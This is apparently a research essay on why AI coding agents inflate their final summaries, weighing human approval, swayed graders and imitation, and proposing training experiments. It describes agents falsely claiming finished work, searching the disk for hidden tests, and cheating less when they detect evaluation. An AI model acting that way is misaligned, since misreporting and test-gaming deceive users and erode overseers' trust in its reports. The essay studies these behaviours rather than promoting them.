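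So praise alone doesn't beat real work, at least with a competent judge and a good rival answer. But an agent that writes an inflated summary has typically done most of the job, and the grader compares it with other attempts that did about as much, so a confident ending only has to tip a close comparison. Wang's experiment suggests that a confident ending can have a larger effect when the judge scores an answer against a list of criteria without seeing a rival answer.

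The main weakness of the case is that outsiders don't know how the companies grade their coding agents. The judge in *Agent-R²* examines the files the agent produced, and a test suite doesn't check the message. OpenAI's account of o3 is the best evidence that graders at a major developer rewarded the appearance of success, but it covers one company's models at one time. Greenblatt's case against Anthropic's models is based on how they behave.

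### A habit that no grader rewarded

Smyth and colleagues point out that the same behaviour could arise even if no grader ever believed a false claim. Their alternative explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it later. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known example in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

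Training is meant to teach coding agents to do the work and report it accurately, but it could instead teach them just to report that the work is done. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they reported, both aims would have produced the same behaviour and the same scores. Training would then not have favoured either aim, and the difference would appear only when a user assigned a job long or tedious enough for the agent to cut short.

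Training tasks can't all be that easy, because an agent learns little from reinforcement learning when every attempt succeeds. But tests could produce the same result on hard tasks. A failing attempt scores 0 whether or not its summary is honest. Training reinforces the attempts that passed, and most of those presumably end with a truthful report of success. The agent would see thousands of rewarded endings of the form "all done, all tests pass" and hardly any in which it admits a gap. Tests don't score an inflated summary higher than an honest one for the same work, but training on them could still teach an agent to end sessions by reporting success.

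Showing the grader more of the work might not help, because Smyth and colleagues note that what a grader can see and how finely it scores are separate choices. A grader could read the entire transcript, notice that the summary overstates the work, and still return a single good score because the code is good.

The two explanations need different fixes. If graders have been rewarding false claims, developers can hide the closing message from the graders or check it against the transcript. If agents have never earned any reward for admitting failure, catching false claims would help only where a caught claim scores lower than an honest admission. Under pass-or-fail grading, both score 0.

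## The case that agents copy human status reports

Agents may have learned to announce success during pretraining, before anyone graded their work. Pretraining data includes many release notes, pull-request descriptions, project updates, product announcements and README files. The people who wrote them had usually finished the work, and most had some reason to praise it. A model that learns to predict such documents will tend to write a final summary that describes the work as finished, even when it isn't.

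The argument is strongest on timing. A programmer who has moved half the data in a database migration normally keeps working, or tells a colleague they are stuck, and describes the completed migration later. An agent writes its summary whenever it stops, even if it stops too early. A model trained on human writing therefore learns that reports come after finished work, an assumption that is much less reliable for agents than for people.

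A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong this pull could be. Suppose 98 of every 100 human reports are of complete work, which is odds of 49 to 1. Suppose also that the agent's transcript contains a sign of a gap, and that such signs are L times as common before reports of a gap as before reports of success. A model that predicts well will then put the odds of a success report at 49/L. If the sign is subtle and L is 10, the model reports success 83% of the time. If the sign is glaring, such as a test that just failed, L might be 500, and the model reports success only 9% of the time.

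A model that merely copies people should hide subtle gaps and report glaring ones. The evidence is mixed. The parts that Greenblatt's agents skipped were mostly hard to check, which fits the prediction. But in his post for Redwood Research, he describes an agent that ran a script to set up new machines, got errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. When he asked, the agent knew about the failure.

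The imitation view offers an innocent explanation for why agents readily admit, when asked, that work is unfinished. People write release notes differently from how they answer "Did you finish?", and a model that has learned both styles will switch when the user asks. The grader explanation also accounts for this, because a grader that scores a single message does not score the answer to a follow-up question.

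### Human excuses

Few people have argued this about summaries in particular, but developers make similar remarks about agents' other habits. In April 2026 Willison quoted Andreas Påhlsson-Notini's complaint that agents are "already too human" and "drift towards the familiar" when a task is awkward. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, an essay about the instructions behind Anthropic's design tool, attributes padded designs to training on web pages. Unless told otherwise, the models add material until every section has a headline, three bullets, a statistic and an icon. A final summary with a bold verdict, a ticked list and a count of tests has a rather similar layout.

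A Hacker News commenter used the same idea to explain why agents avoid deleting old code. According to the commenter, agents assume that somebody had a reason for the way the code is written, which is a good assumption about human code but a terrible one about code the agent has just written itself. This may help explain Greenblatt's failed conversion to asynchronous code, where the agent said it had kept the old functions for compatibility. Human developers often keep old functions for that reason and say so in their release notes, so the agent's explanation was a standard one, but nobody had decided to keep the functions.

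Greenblatt's best evidence for imitation is the excuses an agent made for unfinished work, though he uses them for another purpose. When a reviewing agent told the first agent that part of the job was missing, the first agent often replied that the part was future work, or a documented limitation, or that it had run into time constraints. There were no time constraints, so that excuse makes most sense as something the agent picked up from people who had deadlines.

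He still blames poor grading, and suspects that training may have rewarded agents for stopping early, for example by penalizing length. That could explain why agents stop, but they could still be copying human status reports when they describe their work.

### The same style in a larger dose

Nobody appears to have tested the imitation view directly. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare what agents and people write about their code changes in pull requests and commit messages, which are more public and usually more careful than end-of-session messages.

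*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison. It matches 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects and compares messages within each project. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) uses software to score how closely descriptions match the work. The table also includes a comparison, cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), of changes meant to make programs faster.

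| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median pull-request description | 355 words (Claude Code) | 56 words |
| Median commit message | 73 words (Claude Code) | 10 words |
| Speed improvements whose description mentions validation | 45.7% | 63.6% |
| Similarity score, commit messages | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Similarity score, pull-request descriptions | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Claude Code's descriptions are more than six times as long as those written by the people using it. Its changes were also larger, with a median of 48 added lines against 24, but that explains only part of the difference. The typical human description is 56 words long, which leaves little room for a ticked list and a verdict of "production-ready", so an agent that copied how people describe small changes would write something much plainer.

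In other respects, Claude Code's messages look human. Horikawa's team trained software to tell agents' commits from people's after removing the agents' signatures. It did fairly well until the team compared only commits with messages and code changes of similar size. For Claude Code, the main detector's AUROC then fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. A detector that also used the words of the message and the code reached only 0.600. Claude Code's messages are thus very hard to distinguish from human messages of the same length, as one would expect if the model had learned the style from people and something else had made its messages longer. However, some of the "human" commits may come from agents that left no signature, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

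A supporter of the imitation view could reply that models needn't copy the typical pull request description. *PR4Code* (2026), a collection of pull requests for training and testing coding agents, has a median description length of 13 lines for Java projects and 15 for Python projects, but its longest descriptions exceed 30,000 characters. An agent might have learned mostly from the long, polished ones, or from product announcements, where a row of ticks is normal.

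Copying human status reports does not easily explain the differences between products. In Qi's collection of 1,262 speed improvements, the median description was 39 words for Codex and 393 for GitHub's Copilot. The companies that make these agents probably pretrained their models on much of the same public text, so the tenfold gap more likely comes from later training or from each product's instructions. Use of headings, emojis and "hype words" also varied by agent. Qi's team found more of them in descriptions of rejected changes overall, but the difference disappeared within each of the three largest agents, because the agents that used more of them also had more of their work rejected.

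Codex shows that a model can easily write a short description. Copying people can explain why a summary sounds like an announcement, but it doesn't explain well why one product makes announcements about everything and another doesn't.

### Whether people exaggerate less

If agents learned to exaggerate from people, people's descriptions should be exaggerated too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared descriptions with the code changes, and agents scored slightly higher than people on most measures of similarity (0.83 against 0.78 on one of them). These scores suggest that agents' and people's descriptions are about equally faithful, but they measure only shared wording and subject matter. Adding "fully tested and production-ready" to an otherwise accurate description would hardly change them.

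*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that fitted the code badly. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Cognition's Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. Two of the researchers then sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. The most common fault was claiming a change the agent had not made (45.4%), but 22.0% undersold the work by leaving out significant changes. The method for finding mismatches is crude, since it caught only 55% of the clear cases in a manual check, and the study had no human pull requests for comparison.

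Qi's team also tested some of the claims. They reran 23 rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measured speed improvement, and only 6 delivered it. Of 30 accepted changes, 18 did. These samples are small, and agents had built most of the test workloads for the rejected changes. In one case, Copilot had cached the results of some lookups in a graphics project. When a reviewer asked how much this would save in practice, Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". People also oversell their optimizations, but Qi's team reran only agents' work, so we can't tell from this result whether Copilot is any worse than the developers it learned from.

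### Learning from other agents' reports

Agents are writing more of the text that future models will be trained on. About 6% of the recent commits in Horikawa's sample carried an agent's signature, but agents' commit messages are much longer than people's. If every message had the median length for its type of author, agents would have written about 29% of the words. This estimate is rough because medians don't reflect the few very long messages. Even so, a model trained on today's public code will learn from a good deal of agent prose alongside the human status reports.

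This could explain how the habit grows from one generation of agents to the next. It can't explain why the first agents wrote this way, since they had very little agent prose to learn from. People may be picking up the habit too. The median human commit message in the sample grew from 7 words in 2020–21 to 9 in 2025–26, though some developers probably pasted in an agent's text without its signature.

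The same thing can happen within a single project, without any training, because language models tend to continue the pattern of the text in their context. Greenblatt thinks agents' overselling gets worse because they go "with the vibe of what they see", including their own previous messages and other agents' write-ups. He once had several agents attempt the same task separately and asked another agent to merge their approaches. One of the attempts had obviously cheated, which made its results look much better. The merging agent acknowledged this as soon as he asked, but its description of the approaches had never clearly flagged it, and he wasted time merging the cheat into the rest.

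A developer on Hacker News described a smaller example. An agent had left a to-do note in a file instead of doing the work, and the developer guessed that it had copied a very similar note already in the file. If so, an inflated progress file could do more harm than a to-do note, because agents in later sessions rely on it and may write similarly inflated reports.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on anecdotes. It also requires an earlier inflated report to copy, so it better explains why the habit persists in a project than how an agent acquired it.

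### What the software asks for

Projects partly determine the form of coding agents' reports. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveys projects' instruction files for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Among the files with rules about pull-request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or evidence of verification, and 24.2% require the agent to complete the project's template. Only 9.3% call for brevity or something similar. A template with a heading for testing encourages the agent to write something reassuring under it. But requiring evidence makes an empty claim easier to catch, and these rules don't apply to the final message in the terminal.

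An agent's own working notes may matter more. Many agents keep a to-do list and tick off items as they go, so they can copy the ticked list into their final summary. This would fit Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that when agents strayed from their plans, their reports looked more like the plan than the work.

Copilot's mismatches may be an extreme case. Its commits often contain the line "Initial plan", and Gong's team warns reviewers about leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it" and pull requests with no code changes. Unimplemented changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, and projects accepted only 3.4% of the pull requests whose descriptions matched the code poorly. Some of the unimplemented changes were probably plans that Copilot published and then failed to carry out. A reader would see a description of work that doesn't exist, although Copilot had never reported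 it as finished.

Developers' instructions also play some part. According to the personal blog post *what we can all learn from the claude code source* (2026), Anthropic's internal version of Claude Code told the model to check that its work actually worked before reporting it complete, and not to hedge confirmed results with needless disclaimers. The public version left out both rules. If the post is right, most of the users who complained about overconfident summaries were using a version without the rule against hedging, so that rule probably doesn't explain most of their complaints.

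OverclaimBench allows a rough check on whether the software matters, because seven of the twelve models that Smyth and colleagues tested ran in Claude Code, including the four open ones. This is how the reviews that missed at least one file break down when the runs are grouped by software:

| Software | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
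| Claude Code (seven models) | 433 | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| Other makers' tools (five models) | 341 | 40% | 48% | 12% |

Each model in Claude Code failed to mention the gap in at most 22% of its incomplete reviews, while each model in other tools did so in at least 30%. Models in Claude Code nearly always made some statement about what they had read, and it was usually false. Smyth's team doesn't discuss this pattern and links overclaiming to reinforcement learning. The pattern could come from Claude Code's instructions, or the open models could resemble Claude because their developers trained them on similar text. No model ran in two different tools, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

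## What would tell the three explanations apart

More than one explanation fits the split between Claude Code and other tools, which is typical of the evidence so far. To choose between human approval, swayed graders and imitation, we need cases where they predict different things. The most promising places to look are work that is hard to check, what the agent knows when it writes its summary, differences between companies, and when in training the habit appears.

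### Hard work and hard-to-check work

A false claim earns a reward only if nobody catches it. If raters or graders taught agents to inflate their summaries, the inflation should be worst on work the raters or graders couldn't check. If agents learned it by imitation, the pattern should be nearly the same, because a copied report hides subtle gaps and hard-to-check work often fails without any obvious sign. Finding more inflation on such work wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations.

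In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he sees overselling mostly on large or difficult jobs, jobs that aren't ordinary software engineering, and jobs that a program can't easily check. These features often go together, so his experience can't show which matters. Smyth and colleagues report that METR also found more cheating on the hardest tasks it gives agents, and found that some agents made up accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

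Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models programming problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. Some searched the project's history, some searched the files where the version-control program Git keeps its data, and some searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers.

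A model that cheats less may still inflate its reports just as much, though, so evidence about one behavior is only a rough guide to the other. peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. When Fable cheated, its account of the solution was so convincing that peralice suspected a bug in the grader. Fable had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thought that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

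The best figures on difficulty show the opposite trend. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, Advani found that agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest.

Advani's figures are shares of failures, while Greenblatt describes whole jobs, so both could be right. Suppose agents fail 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones (invented figures). With Advani's shares, about 9% of easy runs and 42% of hard runs would end in a false claim of success. Users would see far more false claims on hard work, even though agents reported a larger share of their failures there.

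Agents may also have been less likely to know that they had failed an easy task, since an agent that stops after a few calls may never run into an error. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On hard tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51 compared with 34.

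The AppWorld data have other limits. The models are old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The agents wrote no closing prose, so the data leave out most of what makes a summary inflated. Advani also excluded 3,120 of the 8,190 runs because the agent stopped without recording success or failure. If most of those runs were on hard tasks, counting them as failures without a false claim would lower the rate of false claims on hard tasks even further. But some of those agents might have claimed success if they had reached the end.

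The figures for individual apps fit somewhat better with the idea that checking matters. Agents claimed success in 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks and 91.9% on tasks in a note-taking app, but only 65.2% on Amazon tasks. Advani attributes this to Amazon tasks involving orders and payments, where failure is harder to hide, while the other two mostly involve looking things up. In the same data, then, false success fell as tasks got harder and rose where failure was easier to hide. Task difficulty and difficulty of checking are clearly different, and an experiment should vary them separately.

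False success was rarest in Advani's telecoms tasks (3% of failures), where the simulated customer could check whether a fix had worked. Agents admitted failure in 79% of the telecoms tasks they failed, compared with 38% in the airline tasks and 28% in the retail ones. The customer's check may not be the cause, because the telecoms tasks differed in other ways. Agents were troubleshooting devices, not changing bookings, and they failed only 11% of their tasks, against 22% in the other two settings. Advani's sorting rule also counts handing the customer to a human as an admission, so agents would look more honest in a setting with more hand-offs.

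Even if the check is responsible, that doesn't favour any one explanation. When a customer replies that the phone still has no signal, the conversation contains an obvious sign of failure. An agent that copies human reports would respond to it, and so would one that had learned which claims graders catch.

Raters and LLM judges find different faults hard to check, which could still help tell their influence apart. A rater who opened Meiklejohn's festival page would have seen the black banner at once, while a judge reading text might miss it. A judge with the transcript can search the commands for a skipped file's name, which a rater with only the reply can't do. Agents should be most careful about faults that people can see if raters taught the habit, and about faults that show up in the transcript if judges with access to it did. Agents let both the banner and the skipped files through,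 but these were mostly different models doing different jobs, and nobody seems to have tested one agent on both kinds of fault.

Greenblatt's forecast offers a slower test. In April 2026 he gave a probability of about 70% that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but thought it very likely to persist where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. If the grader explanation is right, companies will fix the grading where they can measure results, and inflation will shrink there but persist in work they can't measure. If imitation were the only cause, we would have no particular reason to expect better grading on one kind of work to produce this pattern.

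### What the agent knows when it writes

A reader of Greenblatt's post on Redwood Research's blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. If the agent had no way of knowing it had failed, its summary is an ordinary mistake, and we don't need a theory about raters, graders or status reports to explain it.

Sometimes the agent plainly knew that its summary was misleading. In Zhang's example, it mentioned the deleted test in its reasoning just before it told the user that the tests were converted. Most cases are less clear. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, a forum post about OverclaimBench, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ask whether models know that their responses mislead. They count a claim as an overclaim only if the agent's own records contradict it. This partly answers the question, because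 the agent must have had the evidence, but it may not have noticed it. To realise that its review was incomplete, an agent in OverclaimBench has to notice that none of its commands opened a certain file, and it gets no error message about this.

A main agent that delegated the reading to helper agents may have believed a helper's inaccurate report, and Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them. Claude Sonnet 5 used helpers in 61 of its 100 runs, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did in 74. Opus 5, however, seems not to use helpers unless asked, so it almost certainly did its own reading in the standard runs. It still falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and bad information from helpers can't explain those claims.

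An agent can also reason itself into a false claim of success. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest share among eight model families. It reasoned that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Its reasoning notes averaged 1,274 characters in these cases, compared with 486 for other models. Such an agent could have checked but didn't, so there may be no good answer to whether it knew it had failed.

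When Greenblatt asks an agent whether the work is finished, it usually admits quickly that it isn't. He takes this as a sign that the model might have known at some level, though he isn't sure the knowledge was readily available when it wrote the summary.

The admission may be a form of compliance. A user who asks whether the job is finished usually suspects that it isn't, and an agent trained on human approval has probably learned to go along with users' suspicions. One Hacker News commenter found that Claude often gave way when accused of a mistake it hadn't made. An admission is therefore weak evidence until we know how often the agent says the work is unfinished when it has finished it.

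Suppose that an agent leaves half of its jobs unfinished and admits this in 95% of those cases when asked. If it also wrongly says that it didn't finish 5% of its finished jobs, then 95% of its admissions are true. If it does so for 60% of finished jobs, only 61% are true, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers could measure the real rates by asking the same neutral question after finished and unfinished jobs. It would also help to ask which parts are missing, because an agent can't as easily produce a correct list just by agreeing with the user.

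Greenblatt noticed that agents often gave excuses when a reviewing agent raised a problem, but were much more responsive when a human user just hinted that something needed doing. If the question only reminded the agent of something it knew, a reviewing agent's question should work about as well as a user's. The difference best fits training on human approval, since giving way to the user probably scored well in that training. Imitation can also explain it, because people argue with reviewers and apologise to customers.

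Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, call the pattern sheepishness. Models act abashed when caught and then do the same thing again, whereas a person caught overselling would tend to get defensive. Africa and Pfau also looked for knowledge that a model's answer hides. They had Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized model, guess a blogger's gender from a post, and picked out 34 answers that were persuasive but wrong. In 74% of these cases, a simple classifier identified the right gender from the model's internal activity before reasoning began.

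That beats the 50% expected from guessing, but 34 cases is a small number, and the model may not use the information a classifier can extract when it answers. In their main experiments, training models on their own false reasoning had nearly the same effects on unrelated tests of honesty as training them on true reasoning. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion that inflated summaries come from narrow habits rather than a general willingness to deceive. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, similarly notes that models sometimes state an intention to lie in their reasoning and then lie, but that this is rare and self-serving statements are more common.

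There is fairly good evidence that agents often have access to the truth, and much weaker evidence that they are aware of it. Neither separates the three explanations, because a model could omit the truth just as easily because it copied the habit as because it was rewarded for it. It would be more useful to find a properly measured difference in when agents admit things, such as between reporting to human users and reporting to reviewing agents.

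### Differences between companies

If the public text that different companies all pretrain on were enough to produce inflated summaries, their agents should inflate them at similar rates and in similar ways.

OverclaimBench has the best data, because every model except Gemini, which refused three of the five tasks, did the same reviews. Here are the incomplete reviews, sorted by the family of models:

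| Models | Software | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (three models) | Claude Code | 189 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| GLM (two) | Claude Code | 120 | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| DeepSeek (one) | Claude Code | 67 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen (one) | Claude Code | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 (three) | Codex | 219 | 48% | 45% | 6% |
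| Gemini (one) | Antigravity | 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Grok (one) | Grok Build | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |

Every model family misled the user in about two thirds or more of its incomplete reviews. Shared pretraining text would produce this sort of agreement, but so would similar grading mistakes at every company.

The form of inflation varies much more across models than the total. Grok's summaries mostly omitted the gap, Claude's mostly denied it, and the GPT models' did each about equally often. Pretraining on the same text doesn't readily explain this difference, but grading might, since a grader that catches explicit false statements but misses omissions would push an agent towards leaving problems out. The companies don't publish enough about their graders to test this guess.

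Models from the same company also differ. GPT-5.6 Terra claimed full coverage in 34% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Sol in 58%, although both ran in Codex and presumably learned from much the same text. Some of the difference may arise because the two models skipped files on different mixes of tasks.

The agent program could account for much of the variation between companies, since the four model families that ran in Claude Code had fairly similar results. AppWorld's runs, which put models from the same four families into four agent programs, show how strong such an effect can be. In two of the programs, agents recorded no failures in the 2,602 runs that ended with a status. In the other two, they recorded failure in 454 of 2,468 runs, or 18%. An agent program that treats finishing as success could report success on every failed run, even if training contributed nothing.

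Greenblatt reports that some people have told him Codex has less of a problem with overselling than Claude, but is less competent on loosely specified work. This is second-hand. In the table, the GPT models made fewer explicit false claims than the Claude models (48% against 65%), but were far more likely to leave the gap out altogether. Users notice a false claim when it turns out to be wrong, but may never notice an omission, so Codex could have a better reputation without giving its users a fuller account.

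Advani's customer-service figures have the same limitation. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, the lowest share among the eight families, compared with 30–35% for the two Claude models. But Advani counted a failure as false success only when the closing message contained an explicit claim, and put vague or silent endings in a separate group of unclear cases.

Someone still needs to run the same model in two companies' tools, and two companies' models in the same tool, on the same tasks. The SWE-chat logs can't replace this experiment because, as Zhang warns, developers use different models for different jobs.

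### Before and during reinforcement learning

The most direct test would measure inflation in one model at each stage of training. If imitation is enough to cause it, the model should already produce claims of success right after pretraining, when it continues the transcript of an unfinished job. If raters' preferences cause it, inflation should jump during preference training. If graders' rewards cause it, inflation should climb during reinforcement learning on tasks where the grader reads the agent's message.

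No published study appears to have made this comparison for coding agents' summaries. Højmark and colleagues come closest, with four copies of o3 that OpenAI saved between the early and late stages of its reinforcement learning. Besides the experiment on broken promises, they studied coding style, such as whether the model puts text in single or double quotation marks. There is no right answer, so a change can only reflect the model's estimate of what someone wants.

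As with the broken promises, they trained paired versions of each copy on invented documents, this time about whether OpenAI's grader or its leadership prefers single quotes. If R₁ is how often the model uses single quotes when the grader likes them, and R₂ is how often it uses them when the leadership does, the gap is

ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model's behavior follows the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes in rates close to 0% or 100%. For the promise-breaking rates, the gap is about 0.75 for the early copy (40% versus 24%) and about 4.2 for the late one (87% versus 9%).

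On coding style, the average gap over 14 sets of coding tasks rose during training when the documents set the grader against another party, but hardly changed when they set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So the model wasn't just getting better at absorbing whatever it read. The copy from late in training was also more willing to falsify figures in a regulatory report if it had read that graders reward completion, while this made only a small difference to the early copy.

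The team described what graders reward in the documents but deliberately left out how AI models behave, because a model that reads about other models using single quotes might copy them. Simple imitation of the documents therefore can't explain the result.

The experiment measured quotation marks, promises and falsified figures, which are at best related to inflated summaries. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises where the model works as an agent, and the team doesn't know why. The early copy had already been through some reinforcement learning, so it can't show what pretraining alone produces.

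Before the model read any invented documents, it already broke its promise well over 40% of the time in order to finish a task. Afterwards, its behaviour depended more on the grader.

Models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests provide further evidence that reward can produce this dependence. The training raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2. The two models started so far apart that a result from one company's model may not hold for another's.

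There are also hints that the habit predates the current style of training. The models in the AppWorld data date from 2024 or earlier, probably before companies did much reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, yet they claimed success in about three quarters of their recorded failures. They had been through fine-tuning, and most of them probably through preference training as well, so this data can't separate imitation from approval as causes.

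Ideas from pretraining may also persist through extensive later training. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, ran quick tests in which recent models underestimated their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on a capability index. Variengien suggests that models' picture of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from experience solving hard problems in training. If that is right, a copied way of writing reports could persist too. The result also counts against the idea that agents inflate their summaries out of general overconfidence, since models can underrate their abilities and still oversell a particular piece of work.

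### How the causes could combine

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. Imitation could therefore supply the wording of an inflated summary, and rewards from raters or graders could make that wording common.

A toy calculation shows how much the starting rate matters. Suppose that a model falsely claims success on 5% of its unfinished jobs after fine-tuning, and that each later round of training multiplies the odds of a false claim by 1.1. After 50 rounds, the rate is 86%. If it had started at 0.01%, it would be only about 1%. If the reward doesn't depend on the summary, the multiplier is 1 and the rate stays at 5%.

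This would explain why, in Wang's experiment with science questions, only one of the two models trained against the same judge regularly praised its own answers. It would also explain why agents from different companies sound alike in some ways but differ so much in how often they exaggerate.

If the causes do combine, one may explain where the wording came from and another why it became frequent, so it is a mistake to ask which of the three is right. The remedies could also differ. Removing inflated endings from the training examples would slow the process down, but a reward for looking successful might eventually lead the agent to mislead in another way, such as leaving out bad news.

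### An experiment that could separate them

A clean test would start from one model that has only been pretrained, ideally on text collected before coding agents were common, so that its training data doesn't include other agents' summaries. The researchers would fine-tune two versions of it on the same coding sessions, which would end with ticks and claims of completeness for one version and with plain accounts of what was and wasn't done for the other.

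Each version would then go through reinforcement learning on the same tasks with one of four rewards:

- a test suite
- a reward model trained on raters who saw only the closing message
- an LLM judge that reads the closing message
- an LLM judge that sees only the finished files

That makes eight training runs, all in the same software. At regular intervals the researchers would give each model jobs it was unlikely to finish and compare its summaries with the transcripts. They would count false claims, silence and admissions separately, and also count words like "production-ready", which the existing studies mostly ignore. Some jobs should have faults that a person would see at once, and others faults that only the transcript reveals.

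| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Inflation is high before reinforcement learning and stays level under every reward | Imitation |
| It rises only when raters' choices supply the reward | Human approval |
| It rises with the judge that reads the message but not with the judge that sees only files | Swayed graders |
| It rises even when tests supply the reward | The model has learned that jobs end with a report of success |
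| It rises mainly in models whose examples had inflated endings | Imitation supplies the wording and reward makes it common |

Small models would be enough, as they were for Wang's team, but they might not behave like the much larger ones people use. Companies could get part of the answer more cheaply by running their saved copies of existing agents on a fixed set of unfinished jobs. Højmark's team did roughly this with saved copies of OpenAI's o3.

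An outsider could also take real transcripts from SWE-chat, remove the final summary, and have a pretrained model write a new one. They would have to remove the agent's earlier messages too, or the model would copy the agent's tone.

Researchers could also use Højmark's method, fine-tuning one version of a finished agent on documents in which graders reward plain reports and another on documents in which graders reward confident ones. If the summaries changed, the agent would be following its beliefs about graders. If they didn't, graders could still have caused the habit, since a model can learn what scores well without any concept of a grader.

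A simpler test would be to change the prompt. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a study by Xinya Du that did this over 855 Claude Code sessions. Du kept the model and tasks the same but told Claude different things about what would happen to the code. In one version, it would become training data and no human would review it. In another, a staff engineer would review every line and sign off on it by name. Du scored the code by running it rather than relying on Claude's word. The same design would work for summaries. If they became plainer when the agent expected review, that would suggest it adjusts its claims to whoever might check them.

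Recent models make such tests harder to interpret, because they may notice that someone is testing them. peralice added a sentence describing one environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. An agent that recognises an experiment may write a more careful summary than it would for a paying user, so the prompts would have to look like ordinary work.

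## What has been tried to make summaries plainer

Developers can try to fix inflated summaries without knowing what causes them, and most have started with the easiest method, which is to tell the agent not to exaggerate.

### Asking for a plain report

In autumn 2025 Anthropic told developers in *Claude 4 best practices* that its new Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "fact-based progress reports rather than self-celebratory updates". *Prompting best practices* now makes the same claim for Anthropic's latest models as a group. The wording suggests that earlier models did write self-celebratory updates, but Anthropic gives no figures. Any change probably came from the model, because the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, hardly changed. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the parts of Claude Code's prompt that are visible while the program runs,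 before and after the move to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had added 7 lines to a 188-line prompt and removed 26.

By April 2026 Claude Code's source code contained a prompt paragraph about honest reporting, judging by unofficial copies such as *Doing Tasks* and CodeDocs Vault. It tells the model to report failing tests with their output, admit when it has skipped a check, and never describe broken work as done. It also tells the model not to hedge needlessly, for example by calling finished work "partial", and gives the goal as "an accurate report, not a defensive one." A programmer's comment beside the paragraph describes it as a remedy for false claims and puts their rate at 29–30% for one version of a model codenamed Capybara, against 16.7% for an earlier version. Anthropic seems to have added the paragraph in response to this increase. The comment doesn't define a false claim or give the rate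 after the paragraph was added.

Anthropic later published a similar instruction in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) for developers to paste into their own prompts. It requires the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before reporting progress, and to say explicitly what it hasn't verified. Anthropic writes that in its tests this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them. That would be a large effect for so little text, but Anthropic gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how common the false reports were to begin with.

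The guide's separate advice on final summaries is to write for a reader who saw none of the work, open with the outcome, use complete sentences and leave out any labels the agent made up along the way. This should make summaries easier to follow, but an agent could follow all of it and still claim to have finished work that it hadn't.

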